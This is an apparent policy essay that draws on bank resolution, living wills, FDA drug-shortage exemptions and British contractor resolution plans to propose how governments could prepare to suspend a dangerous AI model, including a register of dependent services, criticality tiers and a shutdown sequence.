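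Regulators had usually noticed problems well before a bank failed. GAO found that more than four-fifths of 252 failed banks had appeared on a watch or review list in their last two years, at a median of 631 days before failure. Yet half of the 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. That share fell to about 22% among later failures.

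Reluctance explains only part of this delay. Capital falls after bad loans have caused losses, so a trigger based on capital comes late even for a determined supervisor. The downturn was also so steep that nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less before failing. The watch-list figure covers only banks that failed, and without knowing how many listed banks recovered, we can't tell how often early closure would have been a mistake.

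The 2011 *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation*, by the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General, was more favourable to the rule. It found that regulators generally applied the rule as written and that it limited forbearance towards undercapitalised banks. But 60% of these banks failed anyway, because few options remained once they were undercapitalised. The inspectors general thought regulators had more trouble earlier, when risky behaviour was still profitable.

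GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that supervisors had recorded numerous concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018, but took no enforcement action before both failed in March 2023. GAO had recommended that Congress consider triggers for supervisory action based on unsafe practices as well as capital, but Congress had not enacted any by August 2024. An AI supervisor could easily be in the same position with a popular model whose known weaknesses have not yet hurt anyone.

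### Drugs from banned factories

Medicines are more like AI than banks are in one respect, because enforcement can take away a product that patients need and nobody else makes in sufficient quantity. By 2010, more than 200 critical medicines were in short supply in the United States. Low profits had left few manufacturers, and action by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against unsafe factories made the shortage worse.

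Jones Day's *Regulatory and Legislative Responses to Drug Shortages* (2012) describes a House staff report that blamed the FDA for drug shortages. The staff found that 58% of the drugs on the shortage list came from at least one factory that was correcting problems under FDA supervision, and said that none of the shutdowns followed reports of harm to patients. The FDA replied that its actions were justified. The 58% figure doesn't prove that FDA action caused the shortages, because a drug can come from several factories and run short for other reasons. The lack of reported harm doesn't show that the shutdowns were unnecessary, since inspectors who do their work well will close some factories before anyone is hurt.

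In July 2012 Congress wrote a version of the threshold calculation into law. The U.S. Code's *Coordination; task force and strategic plan* requires FDA staff to consult the agency's shortage experts before any enforcement action or warning letter that could meaningfully disrupt the supply of certain drugs. If the action could cause or worsen a shortage, the agency must compare the risk to patients from the shortage with the risk from the violation. It can skip the comparison when there is an "imminent risk" of death or serious harm. The company can't use the provision as a defence, and nobody can challenge the agency's assessment in court. The duty lapsed in July 2017, and Congress restored it in December 2022.

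Neither the EU's AI Act nor the proposed Kill Switch Act requires such a comparison before an individual order. But even the drug law gives the people who make the comparison a lot of discretion.

In June 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that since 2013 a small group inside the FDA had let more than 20 foreign factories, most of them in India, keep sending certain drugs to the United States after the agency had banned their other products. The exemptions covered at least 150 drugs or ingredients. In 2022 inspectors at a Sun Pharma factory found what looked like metal shavings on equipment and water leaking near areas where workers made sterile drugs. The FDA banned the factory's exports but exempted more than a dozen of its drugs. The next year it banned two factories owned by another company, Intas, while granting them more than 50 exemptions.

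The FDA had reasons for allowing these shipments. It required extra quality checks before the drugs were shipped, sometimes by an independent laboratory, and a former official told ProPublica that this made the chance of a bad drug tiny. Janet Woodcock, who led the agency's drug centre for more than two decades, said the alternative might have been a "totally unknown manufacturer". The agency cannot order companies to make unprofitable generic drugs. It also lifts a ban once a factory has fixed its problems, and ProPublica found that most of the factories on its list were no longer banned by August 2025.

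But several of these factories had given inspectors false or incomplete test results, and the extra checks relied partly on the same companies. The FDA did not routinely test the exempted drugs itself or search its complaint database for patterns of harm. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories, which included reports of about 70 hospital stays and nine deaths. The agency didn't investigate whether the drugs were responsible. Any of these cases may have had another cause, and some patients complained about the same drugs from other makers.

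The FDA was probably right that D was large, but it did too little to find out p after granting an exemption. The exemptions also had no fixed end, and five of the Sun factory's drugs were still exempt two and a half years after the ban. Few people could object, because the agency kept no complete list and first mentioned the practice to Congress in 2024, in a footnote. Two former commissioners said they knew of the exemptions but had no part in the decisions, and one, Margaret Hamburg, was surprised by how widely the agency used them. In September 2025, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2025) were still asking what measures the FDA used to judge the risk of a shortage when it granted an exemption.

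The agency had also helped to create the dependence. It had given Sun more than 250 approvals for generic drugs since the late 2000s, while inspectors kept reporting violations at the company's factories. Woodcock told ProPublica that the agency feared lawsuits if it refused new products because of a company's record. Peter Baker, a former inspector, described the result: "They grew to be monsters and now we can't go back." A government would make the same mistake if it bought a developer's models for its own services while its safety staff were raising concerns.

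Suspending a dangerous AI model is a harder decision than withdrawing a contaminated drug, because the people who benefit from the model may not be the people it endangers. The drug mainly endangers the patients who take it, and the same patients would suffer from a shortage. If a hospital keeps using a dangerous model, the people at risk may have no connection to the hospital, for instance if attackers use the model to break into a power company. Users can be expected to lobby for continued access, while the people who might be harmed don't yet know they are at risk.

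### Whether AI companies are too big to fail

Commentators already describe AI companies as too big to fail, though the phrase covers two different kinds of protection. The government may pay to keep a company in business, or it may be reluctant to suspend a possibly dangerous model and so leave it in service. It could rescue a developer and still suspend its newest model, or let the developer go bankrupt while an administrator keeps every model running.

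In The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?*, the law professor Kevin Frazier compares AI companies to a bank that grew quickly in the 1970s by taking risks that regulators missed, until the regulators had to spend billions to keep it afloat. He argues that leading businesses and government services are adopting AI models just as quickly, so the public would probably have to rescue the companies if one ran out of money or if a model proved seriously flawed. Money would help with the first problem, but it wouldn't fix a flawed model, and the model's users would need something to replace it.

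The financial argument is mostly about contagion. In December 2025, Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* reported that Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, thought a crisis at OpenAI would spread through the companies that supply and finance it. Other firms are buying AI chips partly because they fear being left behind, and those chips serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans. If demand fell, the collateral would lose value and lenders would be exposed to losses. Yet Singh did not think OpenAI was too big to fail, because he did not expect the government to step in.

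There are other reasons to doubt a rescue. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* points out that governments have saved companies for their jobs, as with the carmakers in 2008 and 2009, or for their strategic value, as with the arms manufacturer Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and its collapse would weaken the claim that AI is strategically vital. Other firms could take over its data centres and staff, though at a loss to investors. AI is also unpopular with voters. When OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" in late 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, quickly ruled out a bailout.

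OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also denied wanting one. He wrote that the company should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix, and that others would go on serving customers. That is also an argument for a low D, but only if rivals have enough spare capacity and customers' software would work with the new models, and neither is certain.

Leicht argues that seeming too big to fail helps a developer even if no rescue ever comes, because it reassures investors and makes politicians wary of withdrawing their support. It might also discourage a suspension, although Leicht is writing about money and does not make that claim. An order covering all of a developer's models for months would cut off much of its revenue, so an official who believed the contagion argument would have to add falling share prices and bad loans to D.

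There is no public record of a supervisor leaving an AI model in service because too many people depended on it. The US government did not hesitate over Fable 5 in June, but the model was so new that dependence on it (D) was small, and the formula would have predicted little hesitation. The concern about AI is based on how officials have treated banks and drug factories.

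## How a failing bank is closed while its services keep running

Bank regulators can greatly reduce, though not eliminate, the harm a bank's failure does to the people who use it. They do this through resolution, in which a public authority handles the failing bank in an orderly way, outside ordinary bankruptcy. In terms of the threshold for suspending a model, resolution lowers D, so officials can justify acting earlier and on weaker evidence.

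In an ordinary bankruptcy, a court freezes the company's debts, and its creditors wait while the court works out who gets what. This works for a furniture maker, but a bank's depositors are its creditors, so the same freeze would stop employers from paying wages and tenants from paying rent. Resolution avoids this by separating the bank's services from the firm, so that customers keep their accounts even though the owners lose the bank.

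### From Friday evening to Monday morning

In the United States, the authority that licensed a failing bank closes it. This is either a state regulator or the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It acts once it concludes, often later than it should, that the bank can't pay its debts or has too little capital to continue. It usually appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, as receiver. The receiver immediately takes over the powers of the directors and shareholders, without needing their consent.

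Regulators prefer to close a failing bank on a Friday evening so they have the weekend to work. The receiver first has to get control of the money. It needs to know when the bank's systems finish processing the day's deposits and loan payments, and how to halt or redirect transfers still in progress. Otherwise nobody can determine how much each customer had when the bank failed.

Another bank then has to take over the deposits. Ideally the FDIC has already invited healthy banks to inspect the failing bank's records in a virtual data room, a secure online store of documents. The law normally requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs the insurance fund least. Travis Hill, who heads the FDIC, says staff often needed days to compare bids with the old computer model but need only hours with the new one (Hill (2025), in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*).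 The winning bidder takes over the accounts, and on Monday customers use the same cards as before.

If nobody makes an acceptable bid, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it controls. The FDIC moves the deposits and most of the assets there and keeps looking for a buyer. It can instead pay out the insured deposits, but that ends the bank's services.

Whoever takes over a failed bank needs its staff, software and suppliers on Monday morning. US law lets the receiver hold most suppliers to their contracts, even if a contract allows them to leave when the bank becomes insolvent. The protection is much shorter for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on things like interest rates or currencies. The other party has to wait only until 5 p.m. on the next business day before it can cancel them over the failure, so the receiver has to decide quickly who should take them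 over.

A failed bank's owners bear losses first, followed by its bondholders. Suppose, to simplify, that a bank has recorded its loans at $100 billion and funded them with $80 billion of deposits, $12 billion of bonds and $8 billion of its owners' capital. The loans turn out to be worth only $88 billion. A buyer takes on the deposits together with loans worth $80 billion, and the receiver sells the other $8 billion of loans to partly repay the bondholders. The owners lose all $8 billion, the bondholders lose $4 billion, and the depositors lose nothing. If the loans were worth only $75 billion, the owners and bondholders would lose everything, and the insurance fund and depositors with balances above the insurance limit would share the remaining $5 billion loss.

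Few buyers could take over one of the largest banks in a weekend, so those banks have a different plan for failure. All eight of the largest US banking groups have adopted a strategy in which the parent company files for bankruptcy while its bank and other subsidiaries stay open, according to FDIC remarks quoted by Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The parent has sold long-term bonds in advance, and the bondholders absorb the subsidiaries' losses. Customers deal only with the subsidiaries, so in principle they notice no change. Some other countries plan a bail-in, in which the authority writes off the bank's bonds or turns them into shares while the bank stays open.

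### What a living will contains

A living will, or resolution plan, sets out in advance how a firm could be closed or broken up while its essential services continue. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the 2008 crisis, requires large banking groups to write one. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026), the plan must describe a strategy for orderly resolution if the group fails or comes under severe financial distress. The strategy must work under ordinary bankruptcy law.

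A plan identifies the group's important companies and critical operations and describes how they depend on one another. It has a public section and a confidential one, according to guidance in the Federal Register (2020). The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review it together. According to GAO, they call a weakness a "deficiency" if it could make the plan unworkable and a "shortcoming" if it is less serious. If a group doesn't correct a deficiency, the two agencies can impose tougher capital rules or restrict its growth, and after two years they can order it to sell parts of its business.

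The FDIC has a separate rule for insured banks, not the groups that own them. It focuses on what the FDIC would need to know to run or sell the bank. The FDIC expanded this rule in 2024, after three large banks failed in 2023. Full plans had to include a strategy for giving customers timely access to insured deposits, and the rule strongly favoured a bridge bank.

Hill thought this was the wrong lesson to draw from those failures, because bridge banks had proved so expensive. In April 2025 the FDIC stopped requiring banks to plan around one. It also waived much of the analysis of imaginary failures and told banks to concentrate on the information needed to sell them over a weekend, or to run them briefly while finding a buyer. In June 2026 it proposed going further. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) compares the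 proposal with the 2024 rule:

| | 2024 rule | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Banks with at least $50 billion in assets, with full plans only from $100 billion | Banks with at least $100 billion, which would release 16 of the 48 now covered |
| How often | Every two years for banks in the eight largest groups and every three for others, with updates between | Every three years, with notice of material changes between |
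| Failure scenario and strategy | The bank writes them, although the FDIC has waived parts since 2025 | None, because the FDIC would do its own analysis |
| Parts that could be sold separately | The bank identifies them and any obstacles to a sale | Mostly dropped |
| New operational detail | | A map of computer systems, daily processing cut-off times, and key staff who also work for an affiliate |
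| Review | The FDIC judges whether the plan is credible and can take enforcement action | The FDIC checks whether the filing meets the requirements |

The FDIC has already excused all currently covered banks from filing in 2027. It has also proposed a discount on deposit insurance fees for banks that can fill a data room within a set time or give the agency quick access to their systems. Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026) reports that the largest banks could benefit most.

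Hill supports the change because plans go out of date. A list of key employees filed two years ago is less useful than the ability to produce an accurate one on the day the bank fails. This argument is partly persuasive, and a timed test of a data room would reveal more than a written promise that one exists. But under the proposal, banks would no longer have to look for obstacles to separating themselves from their parent company, or work out which parts someone might buy. If no buyer wants the whole bank, the FDIC would have to do that work during the emergency, unless it had done it beforehand. In *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering*, Bautzer (2026) reports that reactions have been mixed.

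The plans under section 165(d) have not changed, but in May 2026 Hill said the FDIC expected to discuss reconsidering parts of the planning process with the Federal Reserve (Hill, in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*). Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, is more critical and sees limited value in either the plans or the work of writing them.

### Deciding which services must continue

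Not everything a bank does needs protection. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a test for deciding what does. Under the FSB's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), a critical function must meet two conditions:

- the bank provides it to outsiders, not just to other parts of its own group
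- its sudden loss would probably do material harm to those outsiders, spread trouble to other firms or damage general confidence, because both the function and this bank's share of it are important to the system

Authorities decide whether a function is critical in three steps. First they assess the harm if it stopped suddenly, including who relies on it and how soon they would suffer. Severe harm to only a few customers generally isn't enough. Next they look at how many other suppliers there are, whether those suppliers would want the extra customers, and how long a move would take. Finally they examine the particular bank, since a function that is critical at a bank with half the market may not be critical at one with 2%.

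Similar activities can get different results. Access to a current account is critical because people use it every day to pay for things. Accepting new deposits usually isn't, because other banks will readily take them. A business with a ten-year loan already has the money, but one that relies on an overdraft to pay its suppliers could be in trouble within weeks. Small businesses are more exposed than large ones because they often have only one bank, and other lenders know little about them.

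This test depends largely on substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully another supplier can take over a service. Services are easier to substitute when products are standard. For example, another lender can easily take on consumer loans if it can see the same credit scores, but a corporate customer with a complicated, custom-built connection to its bank's payment system needs much longer to move. The FSB therefore suggests making functions less critical in advance by standardising products, making systems work together or encouraging new suppliers.

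A substitute that is normally available may be unavailable in a crisis. The FSB asks whether the main suppliers are so similar that trouble at one would mean trouble at the others. It also recognises that users can't reasonably prepare for every unlikely failure, because doing so may cost too much.

Banks themselves might draw up a different list. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks in the euro area, distinguishes critical functions from "core business lines", which matter because they bring in revenue or profit (*Guidance on the Critical Function Report*, 2018). The two can overlap, but closing a very profitable trading desk may not harm anyone outside the bank.

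The FSB also tells customers not to rely more heavily on a function because an authority has called it critical, and not to assume that they will be spared losses. This advice is sensible, but customers have little reason to follow it if they expect the authorities to keep the function running anyway.

### Contracts, money and access

Even a bank with plenty of money and a willing buyer will fail its customers if nobody can log in to the payment system. The FSB calls the solution operational continuity, the ability to keep running the shared services that critical functions depend on, including computer systems, staff and transaction processing.

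The software behind a current account may belong to the bank, to a service company elsewhere in its group or to an outside supplier. If the bank owns the software, a subsidiary may lose access to it after being sold. A service company may run out of money when the affiliates that fund it fail. An outside supplier may be beyond the resolution authority's reach, or even in another country. The FSB's *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024) sets out what would keep services running under each arrangement, without recommending one over the others.

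A bank's service contracts should prevent suppliers from leaving or changing their prices merely because the bank has entered resolution, provided the bank keeps paying. They should also let a buyer take them over, and let parts of the group that are sold keep using the services for a reasonable period. A new owner may need many months to move millions of accounts onto its own systems. In the meantime, the old group can keep providing the service for a fee under a transitional service agreement.

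A service company within the group should also have enough money to cover its own costs while the authorities stabilise the bank and then restructure it. The FSB asks authorities to check whether the company's cash reserves would be enough if some of the affiliates that pay it failed. The bank also needs enough money to keep paying outside suppliers. The FSB points out that a supplier confident of being paid has little reason to leave, so having this money can partly substitute for a contract that requires the supplier to stay.

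The people running the service also need continued access to software, data and intellectual property, whichever company owns them. The bank can secure this access by putting those assets in the company that provides the service, or by writing access rights into contracts. It should also have a plan to keep essential staff, and an up-to-date map connecting each critical function to the systems, suppliers and companies behind it. The SRB updated its rules on mapping and contracts in January 2025, and the changes apply from the 2026 planning cycle (Agence Europe's *Single Resolution Board updates its guidelines on continuity of critical activities* (2025)).

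These arrangements have drawbacks. For example, separate computer systems make a bank easier to divide, but they are less efficient and can cause more faults in normal times. The FSB limits its advice to routine services such as computing and processing. It doesn't think contracts can secure services that involve taking risks or making strategic judgements. Its guidance is not binding, but national authorities can use their own powers to require changes.

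In 2024 the FSB added a note on cloud services and other digital suppliers, some of which depend on further suppliers that the bank has never dealt with. The FSB found that a few large providers can be hard to negotiate with and hard to replace, and that the bank's data may be held in another country. Banks should identify any subcontractor they know to be essential and make sure they can still access their data during resolution.

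A bank that screens payments with an AI model could include all these terms in its contract with the supplier. They would stop the supplier from cutting off the bank if the bank failed, but they wouldn't keep the model running if the supplier failed or a government suspended the model.

### Plans under pressure

The largest US banks filed their first living wills in 2012. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly found that the latest plans from five of them were not credible or would not lead to an orderly resolution. The five were Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The regulators gave them until October to correct the deficiencies.

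Four of the five banks corrected their deficiencies. Wells Fargo failed to correct two of its three, one of which concerned shared services, the same systems and staff that the FSB wants banks to map. In December the regulators barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the restrictions the following April after it submitted a better plan. The episode is good evidence that a review with penalties can make banks improve their plans. It is weaker evidence on whether the improved plans would work, because none of the five banks then failed.

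Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on Thursday 9 March 2023 and tried to take out another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning instead of waiting until the evening. The bank had filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC only three months earlier.

The FDIC at first planned to give customers access to insured deposits by Monday, but more than 90% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit. Many belonged to technology companies that needed the money to pay wages. On Sunday the government used an emergency exception to the least-cost rule to protect every depositor. The FDIC had looked for a buyer that weekend and found no acceptable offer, so on Monday it moved the deposits and nearly all the assets to a bridge bank. Two weeks later, First Citizens Bank agreed to buy most of the business.

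Customers could therefore use their accounts, while the bank's shareholders and bondholders got no protection. But the bridge bank was expensive. Hill compares a bridge bank to a melting ice cube, because depositors keep leaving and the business loses value while the FDIC looks for a buyer. Similarly, in 2008 customers withdrew almost $3 billion from the successor to IndyMac, a failed mortgage lender, in its first two weeks.

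A shortage of cash made matters worse. The bridge banks for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, along with First Republic Bank, which failed that May, had borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve. The FDIC took on $273 billion of these loans and needed almost nine months to repay them. The penalty interest alone cost the insurance fund roughly $1 billion.

Hill concludes that regulators should aim for a weekend sale and treat a bridge bank as the second choice. First Republic offers some support, because the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase as soon as it closed. But First Republic had been in visible trouble for seven weeks, which gave bidders time to prepare, while Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in two days. The 2023 failures show that a bridge bank loses value, but not that the FDIC could have arranged a sale instead. Potential bidders have told the FDIC that a short deadline makes it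 very hard to bid.

Credit Suisse was a more awkward case. It was one of the world's most important banks, and the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready that would have written off or converted its bonds and kept it open. Instead, on 19 March 2023, the government used emergency legislation to arrange its sale to its rival UBS. The Swiss central bank offered very large loans, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion Swiss francs of UBS's losses on certain assets. UBS ended that guarantee in August without using it.

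Customers kept their services, but investors did not bear losses in the usual order. Shareholders received about 3 billion francs, while holders of bonds designed to absorb losses lost about 16 billion.

Swiss officials feared that using the plan in the middle of a banking panic would start a wider crisis. Converting the bonds into shares, as part of a bail-in, might also have broken US securities law, because American investors held many of them. Hill quotes an FSB report in which staff at the US securities regulator expected "legal challenges" to a bail-in. Years of planning had not removed this obstacle, and the FSB has since set up a task force on it, chaired by the FDIC. The case shows that officials who have a plan may still prefer a rescue, particularly when nobody has used such a plan on so large a bank, but it doesn't show that the plan would have failed.

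In June 2024, US regulators found weaknesses in the plans for winding down derivatives in the 2023 living wills of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. The regulators found serious limitations when they tested whether the banks could do this under conditions different from those in their plans. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve thought it less serious, so it counted only as a shortcoming. Testing a plan this way is more informative than reading it, because a real failure is unlikely to follow the conditions the bank chose.

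By May 2026 the regulators were satisfied that all four banks had corrected the problem, and they found no shortcomings in the 2025 plans of the eight largest groups. The next plans are due in 2027 (RegReport's *Fed, FDIC say no shortcomings found in biggest banks’ 2025 resolution plans* (2026)). No group of that size has yet carried out the strategy in its plan, so the results show improvement only on paper and in exercises. They also don't measure whether the reforms have persuaded investors that governments will no longer rescue large banks.

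### What banks have that makes this possible

The receiver's legal authority is the hardest part to improvise. The FDIC can take control in an evening, move accounts without asking each customer and hold suppliers to their contracts because Congress gave it those powers long before the bank failed. Where the law is less clear, as with Credit Suisse's American bondholders, the uncertainty can be a reason not to use a plan.

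Banks also sell fairly standard products. An insured dollar at one bank is as good as an insured dollar at another, and both banks already belong to the same payment networks. The buyer still has to merge computer systems, but customers don't need to check whether their money will work differently at the new bank.

Much of the funding is in place before a bank fails. Banks pay fees into the insurance fund, and the largest groups have already sold bonds that would absorb their losses. The $273 billion of borrowing in 2023 shows that a fund can be large enough to cover the eventual losses and still have too little cash in the first week.

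A failed bank usually attracts buyers because its customers and deposits are valuable, but large banks attract fewer. Hill thinks the FDIC's standards for bidders are too strict for large banks, and the agency planned a trial, starting in January 2026, to approve some non-bank investors in advance. Looser standards might bring in more bids, but they also raise the chance that the buyer will fail too.

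A failed bank's services are also safe to continue. A bank usually fails because it has lost money or its depositors have withdrawn theirs, and a wage payment from a failed bank does no more damage than one from a healthy bank. The FDIC can therefore keep the accounts open until it finds a buyer. A model suspended as dangerous could do harm if it were kept running.

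## A living will for an AI developer

A living will would let officials look up, before signing a suspension order, which services will stop, how soon that will hurt anyone and whom to call. A good list of users would also give officials a more reliable estimate of the disruption from a suspension (D), and compiling it would push some of those users to prepare. A living will can't, however, make a dangerous model safe to keep running.

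Nobody appears to have published a living will for an AI developer, or a proposal to require one. Recent plans for governing AI deal mainly with other problems. The US advocacy group ARI (2026) wants federal safety standards, independent checks that developers meet them, and confidential reports on how far developers have automated their own research. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework, a stronger federal body for AI safety and a government-wide plan for resilience to the threats AI poses. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI providers cover four phases, from preparation to recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding capability thresholds at which developers must take precautions. The paper compares its aim to fire-resistant building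 codes rather than fire escapes.

A living will for an AI developer is a way out prepared before an emergency. Its parts have to come from bank resolution, financial regulators' work on AI suppliers, and the plans that the British government asks its contractors to prepare, and the rest of the design is inference.

### What Britain asks of its contractors

Carillion, a construction and services company, went into liquidation in January 2018. It had around 420 contracts with the British public sector, for services in hospitals, schools, prisons and the armed forces, according to the National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2023). The government did not rescue the company, but it paid the Official Receiver, a public official who acts as liquidator, to keep the services going while new suppliers took over the contracts.

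Officials had to do this with poor information. David Lidington, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, said they lacked "key organisational information" that would have made the liquidation smoother (Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office lacked ‘key information’ after Carillion collapse, says Lidington*). Sir Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer, later told MPs that it took about a fortnight to find out which other suppliers were using Carillion as a subcontractor. When an earlier scandal hit the outsourcing company Serco, officials needed six months to list the government's contracts with it (Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024)).

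The government then began asking contractors for living wills, starting with Capita, Serco and Sopra Steria. The Cabinet Office's *Resolution Planning Guidance Note* (2021) explains the scheme, which takes effect through clauses in new contracts. The scheme covers services and building projects that a department classes as critical. It can also cover less critical contracts worth over £10 million a year, if the supplier's group has revenue above £50 million and gets more than half of it from the public sector.

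The supplier and the department each write part of the plan:

- The supplier lists its critical public contracts. Within 60 days of a contract taking effect, it explains how its companies depend on one another and how they could keep running if the parent became insolvent.
- Within 40 days it also provides a plan for keeping the particular service going through an insolvency. An exit plan, with the information a new supplier would need, follows within three months.
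- The department writes its own contingency plan, which names alternative suppliers and judges how keen they would be to take the work.

Suppliers update their parts every year, and sooner after a major corporate change or signs of financial distress. The Cabinet Office wants the documents early because a company in trouble will concentrate on survival and have little attention left to plan for its failure.

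The British scheme would need changes to suit AI. It exempts suppliers with very strong credit ratings from the company-level part of the plan unless they get into financial distress. That makes sense for insolvency, but a government can suspend a developer's model however strong the developer's finances are. An AI scheme would have to select developers by how many critical services depend on them. The British plans also assume that a service can continue as long as someone pays for it, but payment can't keep a service running if an order forbids it.

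### What the plan would record

The core of an AI developer's plan would be a register of downstream services. For the hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters, an entry might look like this:

| Item | What the hospital's entry might record | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Discharge letters, the vendor's product and its tier | UK list of critical contracts; critical operations in bank living wills |
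| Model version | The exact version, and when the vendor last tested the product on it | None in the UK or bank plans |
| Resellers | The vendor, the cloud company and the accounts they use | Banks' maps of suppliers; UK plans for key subcontractors |
| Tolerable interruption | One working day before late letters hold up beds | The bank test asks how soon customers would suffer |
| Replacement | Another model or typing by hand, the time to switch and the last rehearsal | UK exit plans and lists of alternative suppliers |
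| Contact | A named person at the hospital and one at the vendor, with night-time numbers | UK template for departments' contingency plans |
| Shutdown and restoration | The service's place in the queue and any tasks it must finish first | Banks' daily processing cut-off times, in the FDIC's 2026 proposal |

No single organization could fill in the whole row. The hospital knows how long it can wait and whom to call, the vendor knows the model version, and the cloud company knows which account the requests come through. A workable rule would make each of them responsible for its own entries and the developer responsible for assembling them.

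The contact is easy to neglect. The written order reached Anthropic after 10 p.m. London time on a Friday in June. The UK government's (2019) template for departments' own contingency plans includes decision-makers' details, with out-of-hours numbers if necessary.

Attackers could use a complete register to choose targets, and competitors would want it too. A cloud company that resells a developer's models may also sell its own, so it is unlikely to give the developer a list of its customers. In Britain a small team at the Cabinet Office holds the company-level information, and other departments normally learn only that it exists and has passed a check. An AI regulator could hold the resellers' entries in the same way. But the British scheme lets suppliers withhold their most sensitive items until they are in financial distress. This would be a mistake for AI, because a suspension can come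 with only hours' warning.

The order of shutdown has the least precedent. If the danger allows a few hours or days, the sequence might be:

1. The developer stops accepting new customers and new tasks for agents.
2. It alerts the contacts, beginning with the services that can tolerate the shortest interruption.
3. Agents finish the step they are on, save a record of what they have done and stop.
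4. The developer cuts off services that nobody outside the customer depends on, along with those that have already switched to a replacement.
5. It cuts off the remaining critical services last. Whether any of them should keep a reduced service is a separate question of safety.

If attackers are already using the model to break into power companies, the whole sequence becomes a single step, and only the order of restoration is still useful. Critical services would normally return first and in batches, so that a rush of waiting requests did not overload the system. Each owner would first have to find out what happened to half-finished tasks, since an agent that restarts might send the same payment twice, and then test the returning service, which may behave differently, as Fable 5 did.

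### Three uses, three tiers

The register needs a way to sort its entries. The FSB's test for banks covers first how badly and how soon outsiders would suffer, and then how quickly others could take over. British departments sort contracts into gold, silver and bronze with a tool based on the impact of a failure, the speed and ease of changing supplier, and the contract's value. A model clause in the Government Commercial Agency's *Call-Off Schedule 24 (Corporate Resolution Planning)* treats every gold contract as critical.

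Measuring time makes the comparison more exact. Let T be the longest interruption a service can tolerate, and S the time needed to get a replacement working. If S is longer than T, people suffer for roughly S − T. No authority has ranked the three uses below, and the times are illustrative.

| | Bank's fraud screening | Hospital's clinical documentation | Marketing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Payments stop, or go through unchecked | Patients go home later, and doctors have less time for them | Almost none |
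| Tolerable interruption (T) | Ten minutes | One day | One month |
| Time to replace (S) | Two weeks to connect and test another model | One hour to start typing; two weeks for another model | Three days |
| Gap (S − T) | About two weeks | None at first | None |
| Tier | Gold | Silver | Bronze |

The bank belongs in the gold tier because its screening is part of a live process. When the model stops, the bank must either hold every transfer or let fraudulent ones through, and both hurt people who have never heard of the developer. The two-week gap assumes that the bank has no second system. If it keeps a simpler program ready to check payments against fixed rules, S falls to a few minutes and the service could move down to silver. A supervisor should want this because the bank would then be easier to cut off.

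The hospital is harder to place. Doctors can switch to typing letters themselves within an hour, but this takes time they need for other work. Suppose the hospital sends home 100 patients a day and each letter takes 15 minutes longer by hand. That would take an extra 25 hours of doctors' time a day, which the hospital could probably manage for a day or two but not for a month. Its tier depends partly on how long the suspension lasts, which an order may not state. It also depends on what the software does. A tool that only drafts letters is silver, but one that also warns doctors about allergies might be gold.

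The marketing tool fails the test at the first step. Its owner could lose a lot of money without it, but the test counts only harm to outsiders. The marketing company may well pay the developer more than the hospital does, so contract value, one of the three factors in the British tool, would be a poor guide for AI.

The number of users also matters. One small bank's fraud screening may not be critical to the financial system, but the same screening at twenty banks could be. Each bank might reasonably rate its own use as silver. Only someone who could see the whole register would notice that all twenty relied on one model and would move them up a tier.

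### How far regulators can measure dependence

Financial authorities have gone furthest towards such a view, but they are still at an early stage. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of the board's members early that year, which received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI use. Only a few tried to assess which AI services were critical, and there was little evidence that anyone had studied in depth how easily firms could replace them.

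The usual method is to survey banks and insurers about how many AI applications they use and how many come from outside suppliers. These surveys generally leave out the AI suppliers. They also rely on each firm's own judgement of what is critical, so they could miss the case of the twenty banks.

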